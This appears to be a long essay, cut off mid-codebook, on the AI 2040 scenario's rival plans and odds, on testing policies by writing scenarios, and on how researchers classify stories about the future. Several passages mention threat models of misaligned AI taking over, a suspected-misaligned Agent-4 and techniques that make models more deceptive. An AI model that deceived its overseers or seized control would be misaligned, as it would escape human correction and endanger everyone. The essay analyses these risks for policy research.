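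Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms control agreements tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine led to its suspension. A secret project using hidden chips might also reach a dangerous level after a decade or so. And as chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous AI will eventually take so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it.

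### Four rival plans and their odds

The scenario also outlines what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029. In Plan D, the companies race, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031, about a year after AI automates coding. In Plan C, the leading American company spends a few months of its lead on safety until its competitors catch up. In Plan B, the United States merges its AI companies into one project under the president and sabotages China's. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and risking war. In Plan S, an international moratorium halts the development of more capable AI.

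In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says that negotiations fail in Plans B, C and D because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The story's branch point therefore depends on whether an American president would let Chinese inspectors into American datacenters, which is a narrower question than whether to race or slow down.

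The table gives the authors' estimates, as Hamamoto reports them from a supplement to the scenario. The odds that each plan happens are shown as the range of estimates from five of the authors. The other two columns give Lifland's estimates of the results if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. C+ is a version of Plan C in which the government also regulates the companies.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
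|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's program | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: burning the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan S has no row because the supplement doesn't score it. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A, but they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so and to produce less progress on safety.

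These numbers are uncertain. The 80,000 Hours summary gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, instead of 3 to 15. It also cites Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Lifland's figure implies a higher risk, a 28 percent chance of a misaligned takeover, even though takeover is only one of the ways Plan A could end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo may have been assuming that governments carry out the plan well, or he may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. Greenblatt (2025), who later became a co-author of *AI 2040*, put the risk of takeover at only 7 percent for an earlier Plan A, which also involved strong international cooperation and a ten-year slowdown. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

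The case for recommending Plan A, which has a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, depends on how much better the result would be and whether advocacy can make the plan more likely. On Lifland's figures, each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47 of a point, whether Plan A starts at 3 percent or at 50. The low odds still matter, because the same effort might achieve more if it went into making Plan C+ more likely or Plan D less deadly.

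### Predictions inside a recommendation

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the text's main proposals are recommendations and that readers should, by default, take everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. In Alexander's slightly different description, the authors stipulate that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America.

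Some passages both predict and recommend. In the story, permits for chips and robots fund a citizens' dividend, which gives every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years. The dividend is a recommendation, and so is sharing it with foreigners. The unequal amounts are a prediction of what American voters would accept, and Kokotajlo would like everyone to get the same in the long run. A reader who took the whole story as a recommendation would wrongly conclude that he wants foreigners to receive less than 1 percent of what Americans get in 2035.

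Most of these predictions are also hard to test. If the United States never offers the deal, nobody will find out how China would have answered or whether the datacenters in Mongolia would have kept the peace. The early chapters are an exception because they describe 2027 and 2028, before anyone has adopted the plan. But even these chapters don't reflect Kokotajlo's own best guess, which is that events will move faster. The default date of 2030 for automating AI research is roughly the year by which Larsen gave it even odds when the project began.

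### Testing a policy by writing its success story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how to test a policy proposal by writing a story about it. The proposal's advocate tries to write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their interests. If the story can't continue without luck or unexplained goodwill, the writer has found a weakness in the policy.

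Retraining programs are one example. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, the former office workers retrain as electricians and builders, but AIs that do research much faster than people then develop robots that can do those jobs too. Retraining fails partway through the scenario unless the writer can explain why the robots would take decades to develop.

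Holding companies liable for the harm their AI does is a harder case. The AI Futures Project puts this policy into *AI 2027* at the point where OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned and DeepCent is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little, because the company is more afraid of losing to China. But the project accepts that liability could work well in a different story, where criminals misuse AI and the courts survive to award damages. The test can therefore only show how a policy performs in the future the writer picked, and people who disagree about that future will disagree about the result.

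The method changed *AI 2040*. Its authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI automated coding, then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, and moved that work up their list of real policy priorities.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a persistent author can nearly always find some way to make a scenario end well. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which the client should require but which doesn't earn the builder the contract. The project suggests asking how much the writer had to change the most likely story to make the policy matter. This is a good question, but advocates are badly placed to answer it about their own proposals.

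Tabletop exercises are a harder version of the test because each player acts for a different country, company or AI. Kokotajlo has taken part in about 100. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research, and they usually end with AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. A few still ended badly. In roughly two games, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent and learned little about alignment for several years. A new American administration then raced ahead and lost control. In another game, the alignment work succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

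These games are some evidence that transparency matters and that an agreement would help. They can't show that anyone would sign one, because the players started with the agreement already made. The evidence is also limited because the organizers wrote the plan, and ten games are too few to support numerical estimates.

### Would anyone do it?

Kokotajlo accepts that Plan A is politically unlikely. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He told 80,000 Hours that the deal with China, a significant slowdown of the companies and total research transparency all seem unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. But he argues that experts in Washington, who know what is possible now, are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI, and that governments have often done the opposite of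 what everyone expected two years earlier. Plan A excludes proposals that its authors couldn't imagine any government adopting, and from the rest it recommends those they thought best rather than most likely.

This is a reasonable way to write a recommendation, but it makes the plan hard to criticize as unrealistic. An objection that would refute a prediction only lowers the odds that a recommendation is carried out, and the authors already put those odds at 3 to 15 percent. A more useful criticism would identify steps that would fail even if people wanted Plan A.

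In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader uses the scenario's own method to question a step in the story. He asks why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies. By 2028 in the story, voters are alarmed, the companies are unpopular, and presidential candidates are competing with increasingly dramatic ideas. The Defense Production Act offers a legal route, and politicians who follow their incentives would probably use it. Plan B includes something similar, with the president controlling a merged national project, but that project exists to beat China. The reader argues that a takeover could just as well accompany a deal, and that the main story doesn't explain why this doesn't happen.

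The preferred order of events has also changed since publication. In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before any serious regulation in the United States. Within weeks, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished they had put the regulation first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restrained its own companies, and the restraint would help immediately if AI progressed faster than expected. In August the team published tentative ideas for domestic rules, such as requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers. These proposals are closer to Plan C+, which the team considers more likely than Plan A but much less safe.

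### Who may know the algorithms?

The most persistent technical objection to Plan A is that it controls chips but leaves researchers free to share their findings. One commenter in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects someone to discover and publish a much more efficient way to train AI, after which superhuman systems could run on modest hardware that inspectors would never find. He wants governments to treat advanced AI research as they have treated research on nuclear weapons and military radar, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading it. Plan A requires almost the opposite, since *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls transparency the main mechanism by which the countries would decide what to regulate.

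In reply, one participant estimates that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so limits on chips would also slow that progress. One author adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. Another participant asks what would happen if the two governments kept a dangerous algorithm to themselves. Each could run it without the other's knowledge, and the agreement would then depend on both being too frightened to try.

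These are good arguments against secrecy, but they don't show that transparency slows research down. The plan's supporters hope that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to give them away. But publishing also attracts researchers, who like to get credit for their ideas. Romeo Dean, another co-author, accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, according to a commenter from a podcast on which he had appeared.

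Another commenter doubts that they could, and illustrates why with a short scenario. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new dataset, and its models become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are also dealing with complaints about bias in European models and about an ocean datacenter that harms fish. By the time anyone has talked to the Indian regulators, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Months later there are signs that it makes models more deceptive, and the president has to threaten other leaders over a technical score that few people understand. The commenter thinks this system could slow progress by a factor of two at most. He would rather dismantle AI chip factories, which governments can find and count.

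The author who answers him thinks this is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worries about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would compete with far more advanced public AI, but in a world that had given up making chips it could gain a decisive lead. The commenter replies that spies would probably discover the project and that somebody would then bomb it. Neither can settle the matter by argument, but the exchange shows why it is useful to scrutinize scenarios. The commenter's objection to "regulation" in general would have been easy to dismiss, but the story of the Indian dataset shows which office is too small and the month it loses control.

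### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

In the newsletter post *Superintelligence soon*, economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economics of *AI 2040* weak and wonders what that means for everything built on it. He recalls the courtroom rule that a jury may disregard all of a witness's testimony after catching one lie. That rule is too harsh for a scenario, because its parts don't all depend on each other. If growth never comes near 50 percent a year, a $1 million dividend is impossible, but inspectors can still count chips.

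He is right, however, that a long story offers many chances to be wrong. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. Every step is likely, but the story will probably not come true. Adding a step can never make a story more probable, because every future that contains all eleven events also contains the first ten.

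People find this rule hard to apply. In the best-known experiment from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second description. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

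Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the suspension. For a similar pair of questions, the means were 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

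The invasion and the price rise each supply a cause, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Most readers of a scenario likewise see the outcome only as part of a story and never estimate its probability on its own. But the test items were single sentences about very unlikely events, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a 90-page document with footnotes.

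Asking for counts instead of percentages can also reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25 percent did. A scenario writer could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 futures that start from today and estimate how many contain the deal with China, and how many of those still have it in 2040.

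### What detail is good for

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because a critic can make almost any future look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound. If the true probability of each step in a ten-step chain is 90 percent rather than 80, the whole chain has a 35 percent chance instead of 11.

More importantly, few authors are predicting the exact chain. Suppose each of the ten steps has substitutes that would lead to much the same outcome. The summit might happen in 2030 rather than 2029, or Britain might propose the deal. If some acceptable version of each step has a 95 percent chance, the whole family of stories has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, even though the published version still has only 11 percent. The odds given for *AI 2040* are for a family of this kind, Plan A or something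 like it. This defense works only if authors can tell which details are interchangeable. Moving the summit by a year changes little, but an agreement without inspectors belongs to a different family.

The AI Futures Project's other defense is that detail exposes mistakes. Pethokoukis can dispute a figure of 50 percent growth in 2032, but he would have had nothing to object to in "the economy will grow rapidly". For this purpose a scenario doesn't need to be probable, and a wrong detail is useful if someone corrects it. But the project admits that a scenario doesn't show which details are important or how confident its authors are in each. It is awkward to write that the government nationalizes an AI company "with 38% probability". The project also warns that writing a scenario can make its authors overconfident, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them.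 Tversky and Kahneman found much the same effect.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues explains how planners can use scenarios without believing them. It recommends that planners choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those nobody has prepared for, and work out a response to each. It also recommends that they agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Preparing for a difficult future often produces tools that help in easier ones. Sarma and colleagues add that narrative methods may be particularly useful for thinking about sudden breaks from a trend, which quantitative models handle badly.

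The report is a synthesis that language models drafted and RAND's researchers checked, so it adds an argument rather than new data. The argument justifies using *AI 2027* or *AI 2040* as an exploration, whatever status the authors claimed, but planners who do so cannot also say that the story shows what is coming.

### Do readers notice the label?

All this assumes that readers know whether a scenario is a prediction, a recommendation or an exploration. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this with AI scenarios. Researchers could easily do so by giving the same story to randomly chosen groups, with a disclaimer for only some of them, and asking how likely the events are and what the authors want governments to do. So far the evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from people interested enough to write about a scenario or comment on it.

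Several readers missed the label or misread what it covered. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a hardware engineer told Kokotajlo that he had announced "there's a year left", or perhaps two, before something irreversible happened. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because the team's medians were all later than 2027. The engineer replied that many others had also taken the year as a confident forecast, because it was what the team had become best known for.

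Careful readers also misread scenarios. Hamamoto reread *AI 2040* in October 2026 and published corrections to his July guide. He had presented 42 percent as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, but it is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. The chance that Plan A happens at all is far lower. Hamamoto had also described Plan S as extreme, though the authors think it might be the better plan. Kokotajlo complains that people accuse him of proposing a powerful global regulator, when each country in Plan A regulates its own companies. He suspects that many of these critics haven't read it.

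The scenario's length makes it harder for readers to tell prediction from recommendation. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that many people who ought to read the scenario won't, because it is so long and inaccessible. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter doubts that politicians will get past its stranger ideas. People who rely on summaries never see the footnotes and supplements that separate recommendations from predictions. Even the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, who had studied the scenario, found it hard to tell which parts were ideal and which were concessions to feasibility. Kokotajlo said he felt a bit bad about this. The team had noticed the problem before publication and written a supplement to address it, but he thought they could have been clearer.

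## How researchers code stories about the future

Misreadings like Hamamoto's come to light one reader at a time. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of scenarios need a more uniform method, so they code them by assigning texts or passages to categories. They must first collect the material and decide what counts as one unit, such as a passage, a scenario or a whole set. They also either borrow categories from an existing theory or develop their own from the material.

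Each coding decision limits what researchers can find. If they assign a single code to each document, for example, they miss the change of framing partway through *AI 2027*.

Two invented stories make the methods easier to compare. In both, AI systems run every ministry of a small country by 2045. In "The Vote", parliament debates the handover for a year and approves it by 51 votes to 50. In "The Drift", each ministry hands over one task at a time because software costs less than staff, and nobody ever decides on the handover as a whole. "The Vote" frames the outcome as a choice and "The Drift" frames it as a trend, so a method that captures framing should code them differently.

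### Dator's four futures

Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, started out believing that good data and scientific models would reveal the one true future. But he kept meeting confident accounts of it that contradicted each other, and each made sense if he accepted its premises. He decided to study images of the future instead. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls collecting them from long-range plans, politicians' statements, laws, science fiction, opinion polls, his own students, and the last paragraphs of essays that ended by asking what comes next. He concluded that all of them belonged in one of four piles, or archetypes:

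- Continuation, which he usually calls continued growth, is the official view of modern governments. The economy keeps growing, and schools and institutions exist to keep it growing.
- Collapse can have any cause, from a pandemic to a failure of imagination. It ends in extinction or in a lower stage of development.
- Discipline means that people reorganize society around shared values, for example to live within natural limits.
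- Transformation means that technology changes society, and perhaps people themselves, beyond recognition.

Dator left out the image of an unchanging future, which was once common in societies that hardly changed, and the belief that whatever will be, will be.

He uses the four futures mainly in workshops. Each group is assigned one, works out how to make the best of it, and then lists five things to do now to bring about the parts it likes and five to prevent the rest. He insists that none of the futures is the best or worst case and that all are equally likely in the long run. These claims keep participants from dismissing their assigned future, but they aren't findings about the images he collected.

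Dator's archetypes are too coarse to distinguish some AI scenarios. He contrasts his futures with sets that take high, medium and low values of the same variables, and the OECD's four scenarios are a set of that kind. At least three of them, in which AI progress stalls, slows or continues, would probably all count as continuation. Dator also reports that most of the images he sorted fit naturally into a single archetype, though some seemed to overlap. Another reader would need rules for the overlapping images to repeat his sorting.

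A larger and better-defined collection came from Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them by their narratives. They took their categories from the Global Scenario Group, an international team that had published a set of sustainability scenarios in 1997. It has three types of world, each with two variants:

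| World type | Variants |
|---|---|
| Business as Usual | Market Forces, Policy Reform |
| Barbarization | Breakdown, Fortress World |
| Great Transitions | Eco-Communalism, New Sustainability Paradigm |

Hunt and his coauthors judged four of the six variants distinct enough for discussions with the public and other interested groups, leaving out Breakdown and Eco-Communalism. They concluded that scenarios which look very different tend to converge on the same few themes. Some of that convergence may be due to borrowing, since the Global Scenario Group's work came out at the start of the period and later authors could have drawn on it. The coding method may also contribute, because coders who begin with six categories can find at most six kinds of story.

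The scheme shows that an archetype can include information about causes, although most don't. Market Forces and Policy Reform belong to the same type of world, but their names distinguish a future that markets produce from one that governments have tried to steer.

### What became of 78 scenario sets

The most ambitious use of archetypes is to compare scenarios with what happened afterwards. In *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024) suspected from years of consulting that a field such as farming or higher education tends to begin in a baseline, pass through either a collapse or a "new equilibrium", and eventually reach a transformation.

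New equilibrium replaces Dator's discipline. In this archetype, the existing system makes compromises to survive, as when governments bailed out banks in the Great Recession. Collapse is also milder than in Dator's scheme because it includes economic stagnation. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* explains that practitioners broadened the definitions so that the archetypes would suit various topics. As a result, two studies can both count "collapses" even if the term refers to a recession in one and includes human extinction in the other.

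Hines and his team coded in two steps. They first matched every scenario in a set to an archetype and rated the fit as high, medium or low. In one scenario from a set that Dow Chemical commissioned in 2004 about the chemical industry, the main centers of production move to the Middle East, Russia and Central Asia. In another, Asian companies threaten to dominate the industry's growth. The team coded both as new equilibrium with a high fit, because the industry still works in much the same way. Either future might have felt more like a collapse to people at Dow, but the team deliberately coded what happens to the field rather than how it looks to the people in it.

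In the second step, the researchers judged what the field had done since the scenarios appeared, so they were coding history rather than text. Only 25 of the 78 scenario sets covered a period that had already ended.

| Where the field had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 sets that had reached their end date |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the baseline | 33% | 12% |
| Collapse, new equilibrium or between the two | 58% | 68% |
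| Transformation | 9% | 20% |

Seven fields had reached a transformation. Five got there through a new equilibrium, including South African politics after the Mont Fleur scenarios of 1992. One took a path between collapse and new equilibrium, one went straight from the baseline, and none went through collapse alone. This goes against the popular idea that big changes need a crisis, but Hines and colleagues acknowledge that seven cases are too few to settle it.

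Part of the pattern comes from the method. Every field starts in the baseline by definition, so the first stage of the sequence always appears. The team found over 100 sets but discarded any that contained a scenario that fit the archetypes poorly, so the study can't show how many scenarios the archetypes cover. Hines's own consulting projects supplied 21 of the candidate sets. The team also had no criteria for deciding when a field had moved from one stage to the next. They leave that to future research and accept that others will judge some cases differently.

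Under both Dator's and Hines's definitions, The Vote and The Drift end in transformation, because the ministries now run by entirely new rules. The codes don't show that one member of parliament could have prevented the transformation, because archetypes describe how a story ends and usually leave out whether anyone chose that ending.

How a coder classifies a story's ending can depend on which field the coder is studying. A coder studying human society would classify the race ending of *AI 2027* as a collapse, since almost everyone dies, while one studying the economy could call it a transformation, because robots keep building.

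### Categories from science fiction films

In grounded theory, a social science method, a researcher looks for recurring patterns in the material, groups them, and revises the groups as new cases come in, instead of starting with someone else's categories. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, applied this method to 140 science fiction films set in the future. They had been looking at how futurists use Dator's four archetypes, as they explain in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, and wanted a new set of ready-made images that organizations could build scenarios from.

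According to Cherryflava's blog post *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, each film's storyline was assigned to one of six archetypes: Growth & Decay, Threats & New Hopes, Wasteworlds, The Powers That Be, Disarray, and Inversion. The list includes growth only with decay and hope only with threats.

That gloom is probably better evidence about films than about the future. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* cautions that the narrative logic of science fiction may neglect real social situations. A parliamentary vote won by a majority of one would make a better film scene than a ministry buying slightly better software every year. Categories taken from films are therefore likely to be poorly suited to anything like The Drift.

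A smaller study, *Instant Futures*, avoids one weakness of fixed schemes by keeping the stories that don't fit its main categories. The researchers sorted 88 student stories about undesirable futures into seven categories. Five have names from popular science fiction, such as *Wall-E* for a dead world without nature. The other two are "none", for stories with no visible science fiction motif, and "other", for rare influences. The researchers admit that the names are somewhat arbitrary, but the last two categories let readers see how often the main five fail.

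### Computer-assisted text analysis

Coding 140 films or 78 sets of scenarios takes a lot of time. Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used quantitative text analysis to extract material for each of Dator's four archetypes from documents about the future. They then wrote four complete scenarios from this material by hand, and tried the method in a case study on the future of work. They report that it saves a great deal of time without making the scenarios worse.

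Whereas Hunt's team coded in the usual direction, assigning finished scenarios to categories, Fergnani and Jackson started with the categories and produced new scenarios to fill them. They were looking for four futures from the outset, so the fact that they ended up with four isn't evidence of how many the documents contained.

A researcher could use similar software to sort existing texts, but methods that rely on which words occur together are known to miss differences in meaning. "The treaty prevented a collapse" and "the treaty caused a collapse" differ by one word, and a count of words about collapse would be the same for both. The Vote and The Drift would also look similar, because both mention ministries, software and costs throughout. Current language models can easily tell such sentences apart, but someone still has to decide what to ask them. A model that sorts stories into Dator's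 archetypes will leave out the same information as a person who does.

### Coding the assumptions of the people who make scenarios

Archetypes describe the content of a future, but researchers also classify what the people who produce it assume about the future in general. In *Six foresight frames*, Minkkinen, Auffermann and Ahokas (2019) started from five traits of future-oriented thinking, such as a long time horizon and a belief that one can influence events. Rating each trait high or low would have given 32 types, which they considered too many. They instead used two dimensions, how unpredictable the people involved think the future is and how much they want to change it. Combining three levels of the first with two of the second gives six frames.

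| | Mostly predictable | Deeply uncertain | Too open for coherent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change pursued | Predictive: estimate the probabilities of outcomes | Scenaric: explore several futures without probabilities | Critical: question what people now assume about the future |
| Much change pursued | Planning: work out the steps to a fixed goal | Visionary: aim for a broad goal by an uncertain path | Transformative: try out new paths now, without a fixed outcome |

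A "frame" in this sense is a set of assumptions that guides an organization's work, whereas framing is a property of the resulting text. The unit of analysis is therefore a process, such as a ministry's regular review of future risks. Minkkinen and his coauthors studied three such processes in Finnish security policy, using public documents and nine interviews. They placed each process on the grid by discussing it among themselves, then tested the placements in a workshop with people who had taken part.

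The Finnish processes mostly used the predictive, planning or scenaric frame. None clearly used the visionary, critical or transformative frame, perhaps because people who work on security tend to think about preparing for threats. The work also tended to start with open-ended scenarios and move towards estimates of probability.

The team then applied the grid to Singapore, the United Kingdom, Wallonia and Russia, using published descriptions. A draft of Russia's science and technology foresight for 2030 contained two scenarios, "technological adaptation" and "technological leap". They differed only slightly, and the leap was the official target, so the team placed Russia's work in the predictive and planning frames. A document can therefore contain more than one scenario even when the people who produced it assume a largely predictable future.

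The authors describe placing processes in their grid as a way to make sense of them rather than a strict scientific classification. They developed the grid mainly from one policy field in one small country, and they have no systematic way to measure which frame prevails in a process.

The grid overlaps only partly with choice, trend and open framing. Predictive work often produces trend framings, and scenaric work produces open ones, but none of the grid's frames corresponds to a choice between a few alternatives. The second question, about change, concerns what the organization wants to achieve rather than what the characters in a story can do. The Drift could therefore belong in either row, depending on why an organization published it. This makes the second question closer to claimed status than to framing.

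### Is the future open or closed?

Camilo Sanchez and four colleagues adapted these two questions to code texts in *Let's Talk Futures*, their review of research on human-computer interaction. The question about change became a code for stance, which can be predictive, explorative or normative, as in the typology by Börjeson and colleagues. The question about unpredictability became a code for how a text handles uncertainty. A text is narrow if it leaves little room for the future to change course, and open if it allows for possible changes, unknown factors or connections between several futures.

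Coding stance and uncertainty separately is an improvement on a single scale from "predictive" to "open". A single scale would have no place for a text that promotes one vision while acknowledging what might prevent it, as *AI 2040* often does. The review also codes which factors besides technology a text considers and the beliefs behind its story, a category that draws partly on Dator.

The team searched the full text of papers from 11 major journals, conferences and magazines, because many researchers describe the future without mentioning it in the title. They kept 2,621 of the most cited papers from 2008 to 2023 and read the introductions, discussions and conclusions. Most contained little about the future. Another 259 mentioned it in passing, for example by expressing the hope that everyone would one day carry the device they described. The remaining 205 covered the future in more depth,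 including one written as an invented memo from an ethics board. The team read these papers in full.

Many of the 205 papers in the review explored uncertainty, but few looked 50 or 100 years ahead. The review found that even papers about deliberately speculative designs often assumed that the future would continue in a straight line from existing technology. A reader could easily miss this assumption, since an unusual future can still follow from a trend.

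The review illustrates its findings with quotations and doesn't report how many of the 205 papers were narrow and how many were open. The team measured agreement between coders on which papers to select, but not on how to apply these categories. They chose papers partly by citation count, so the results describe influential work rather than the whole field.

The distinction between open and narrow doesn't quite match choice, trend and open framing either. The Drift would count as narrow. The Vote would probably count as open, since one more vote against the handover would have stopped it, but so would a story with an open framing, in which nobody knows whether there will be enough chips. The difference between these last two stories matters because a government can influence a decision by persuading people, but can only prepare for an unknown supply of chips or try to find out more.

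Barnett and colleagues reviewed computing papers that use scenario methods to explore new technologies. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "speculative design" and "scenario building", and kept 59 of 555 records from 2015 to early 2025. The number of these papers rose from about two a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 were mainly about AI.

They coded each paper by its main objective:

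| Main objective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what the people affected need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalized groups imagine their own technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke reflection on ethics | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive new technologies | 5 |

A second code recorded how much influence participants had. In 21 papers, researchers only consulted them, for instance by asking them to rank options. In 13, participants could change what the researchers had written, and in 17 they helped to create the scenarios. They had real control in five papers, all with scenarios by non-experts. The remaining three had no participants. When the objective was to find out what people need, which was the most common one, researchers tended only to consult participants.

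This coding shows who writes about the future and why, which matters because a scenario by tenants may contain different choices from one by engineers. But Barnett's team didn't code how the scenarios present the future, so the coding wouldn't show whether the tenants and engineers both presented it as a trend, or both as a choice. The two reviews examined many of the same journals and conferences, but one included 205 papers and the other 59, largely because they used different definitions of writing about the future.

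### Three manifestos about AI

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, is the study closest to the subject of framing in AI texts. It compares one prominent text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, from those who warn of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from those who want faster progress; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), from scholars who focus on the harm AI does today.

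The researchers asked four sets of questions about each text: what the future society will look like; who wins and loses, and which values count; whether AI is a further step in the history of technology or a break with it; and whether its development is inevitable or people can shape it. Archetypes don't cover the last question. The Drift and The Vote both end with AI in charge of the ministries, but The Drift would score low on human agency and The Vote would score high.

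Oldenburg and Papyshev found the same structure in all three texts, which differ on nearly everything else. Each text presents the future as largely fixed unless people follow its advice, and each places humanity at a critical juncture.

| Text | What it expects | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Governments agree to halt or strictly limit development |
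| Andreessen | Technology and markets bring growing abundance | Governments stay out of the way |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Affected communities gain power over research, including the power to refuse a technology |

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table. A doctor who says that an infection will kill an untreated patient is making a conditional prediction, and offers it because treatment can change the outcome. MIRI's text likewise describes a strong trend and then a decision that could stop it, so much of it is a choice framing. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR explicitly rejects determinism, but they still count its warning about inequality as a structural kind of determinism, a standard that nearly any warning would meet.

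Their criticism is more convincing if it is about how few options the texts offer. MIRI's text, as they read it, leaves only a global halt or catastrophe, and Andreessen's dismisses regulation from the start. A text can present people as having plenty of power to choose and still offer them too few options. That is a fair criticism of a choice framing, but it is different from saying that the text treats the future as fixed.

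The study's design also made its main finding likely. Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to examine how the three camps "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes that the camps do this. They chose manifestos, which tend to present their programs as urgent. A technical report or policy brief from the same camps might have been more tentative. Because they used only one text per camp, they can't separate a movement's views from a document's style. They describe the result as a snapshot and don't claim to cover every position.

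They also find deterministic assumptions in the policies of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. For example, the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk, which in their view presumes that officials can identify the risks in advance. A 2023 American order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which they take to imply that more computing power means more danger. These are reasonable criticisms of the two rules, but a category that applies to MIRI, Andreessen, DAIR and six governments can't be used to distinguish between them.

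Their question about agency is still the most useful one in these studies for coding AI scenarios, but it combines several things that can vary independently. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a drift that could happen without anyone choosing it, but also calls for laws and international coordination to stop it. A coder who had to choose between "inevitable" and "open to human agency" could support either answer with quotations from the paper.

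## Coding an AI scenario step by step

Asking coders several narrow questions, with rules for combining the answers, leaves them less room to disagree than asking only whether a future is inevitable. The small codebook below is an illustration that nobody has tested with independent coders, and other readers may disagree with some of the codes that follow.

### Five questions and a set of rules

The coder asks five questions about each passage:

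1. Is there a branch point, and does a particular person or institution decide what happens there?
2. Is the subject of the decisive verb an actor, such as a president, or a force, such as competition? The decisive verb reports the event on which the rest of the passage depends.
3. How many end states are still possible when the passage ends?
4. Does the author give probabilities, or call one outcome likely?
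5. What could a policy change: someone's decision, the force behind events, or only how well people prepare?

The answers lead to one of four codes:

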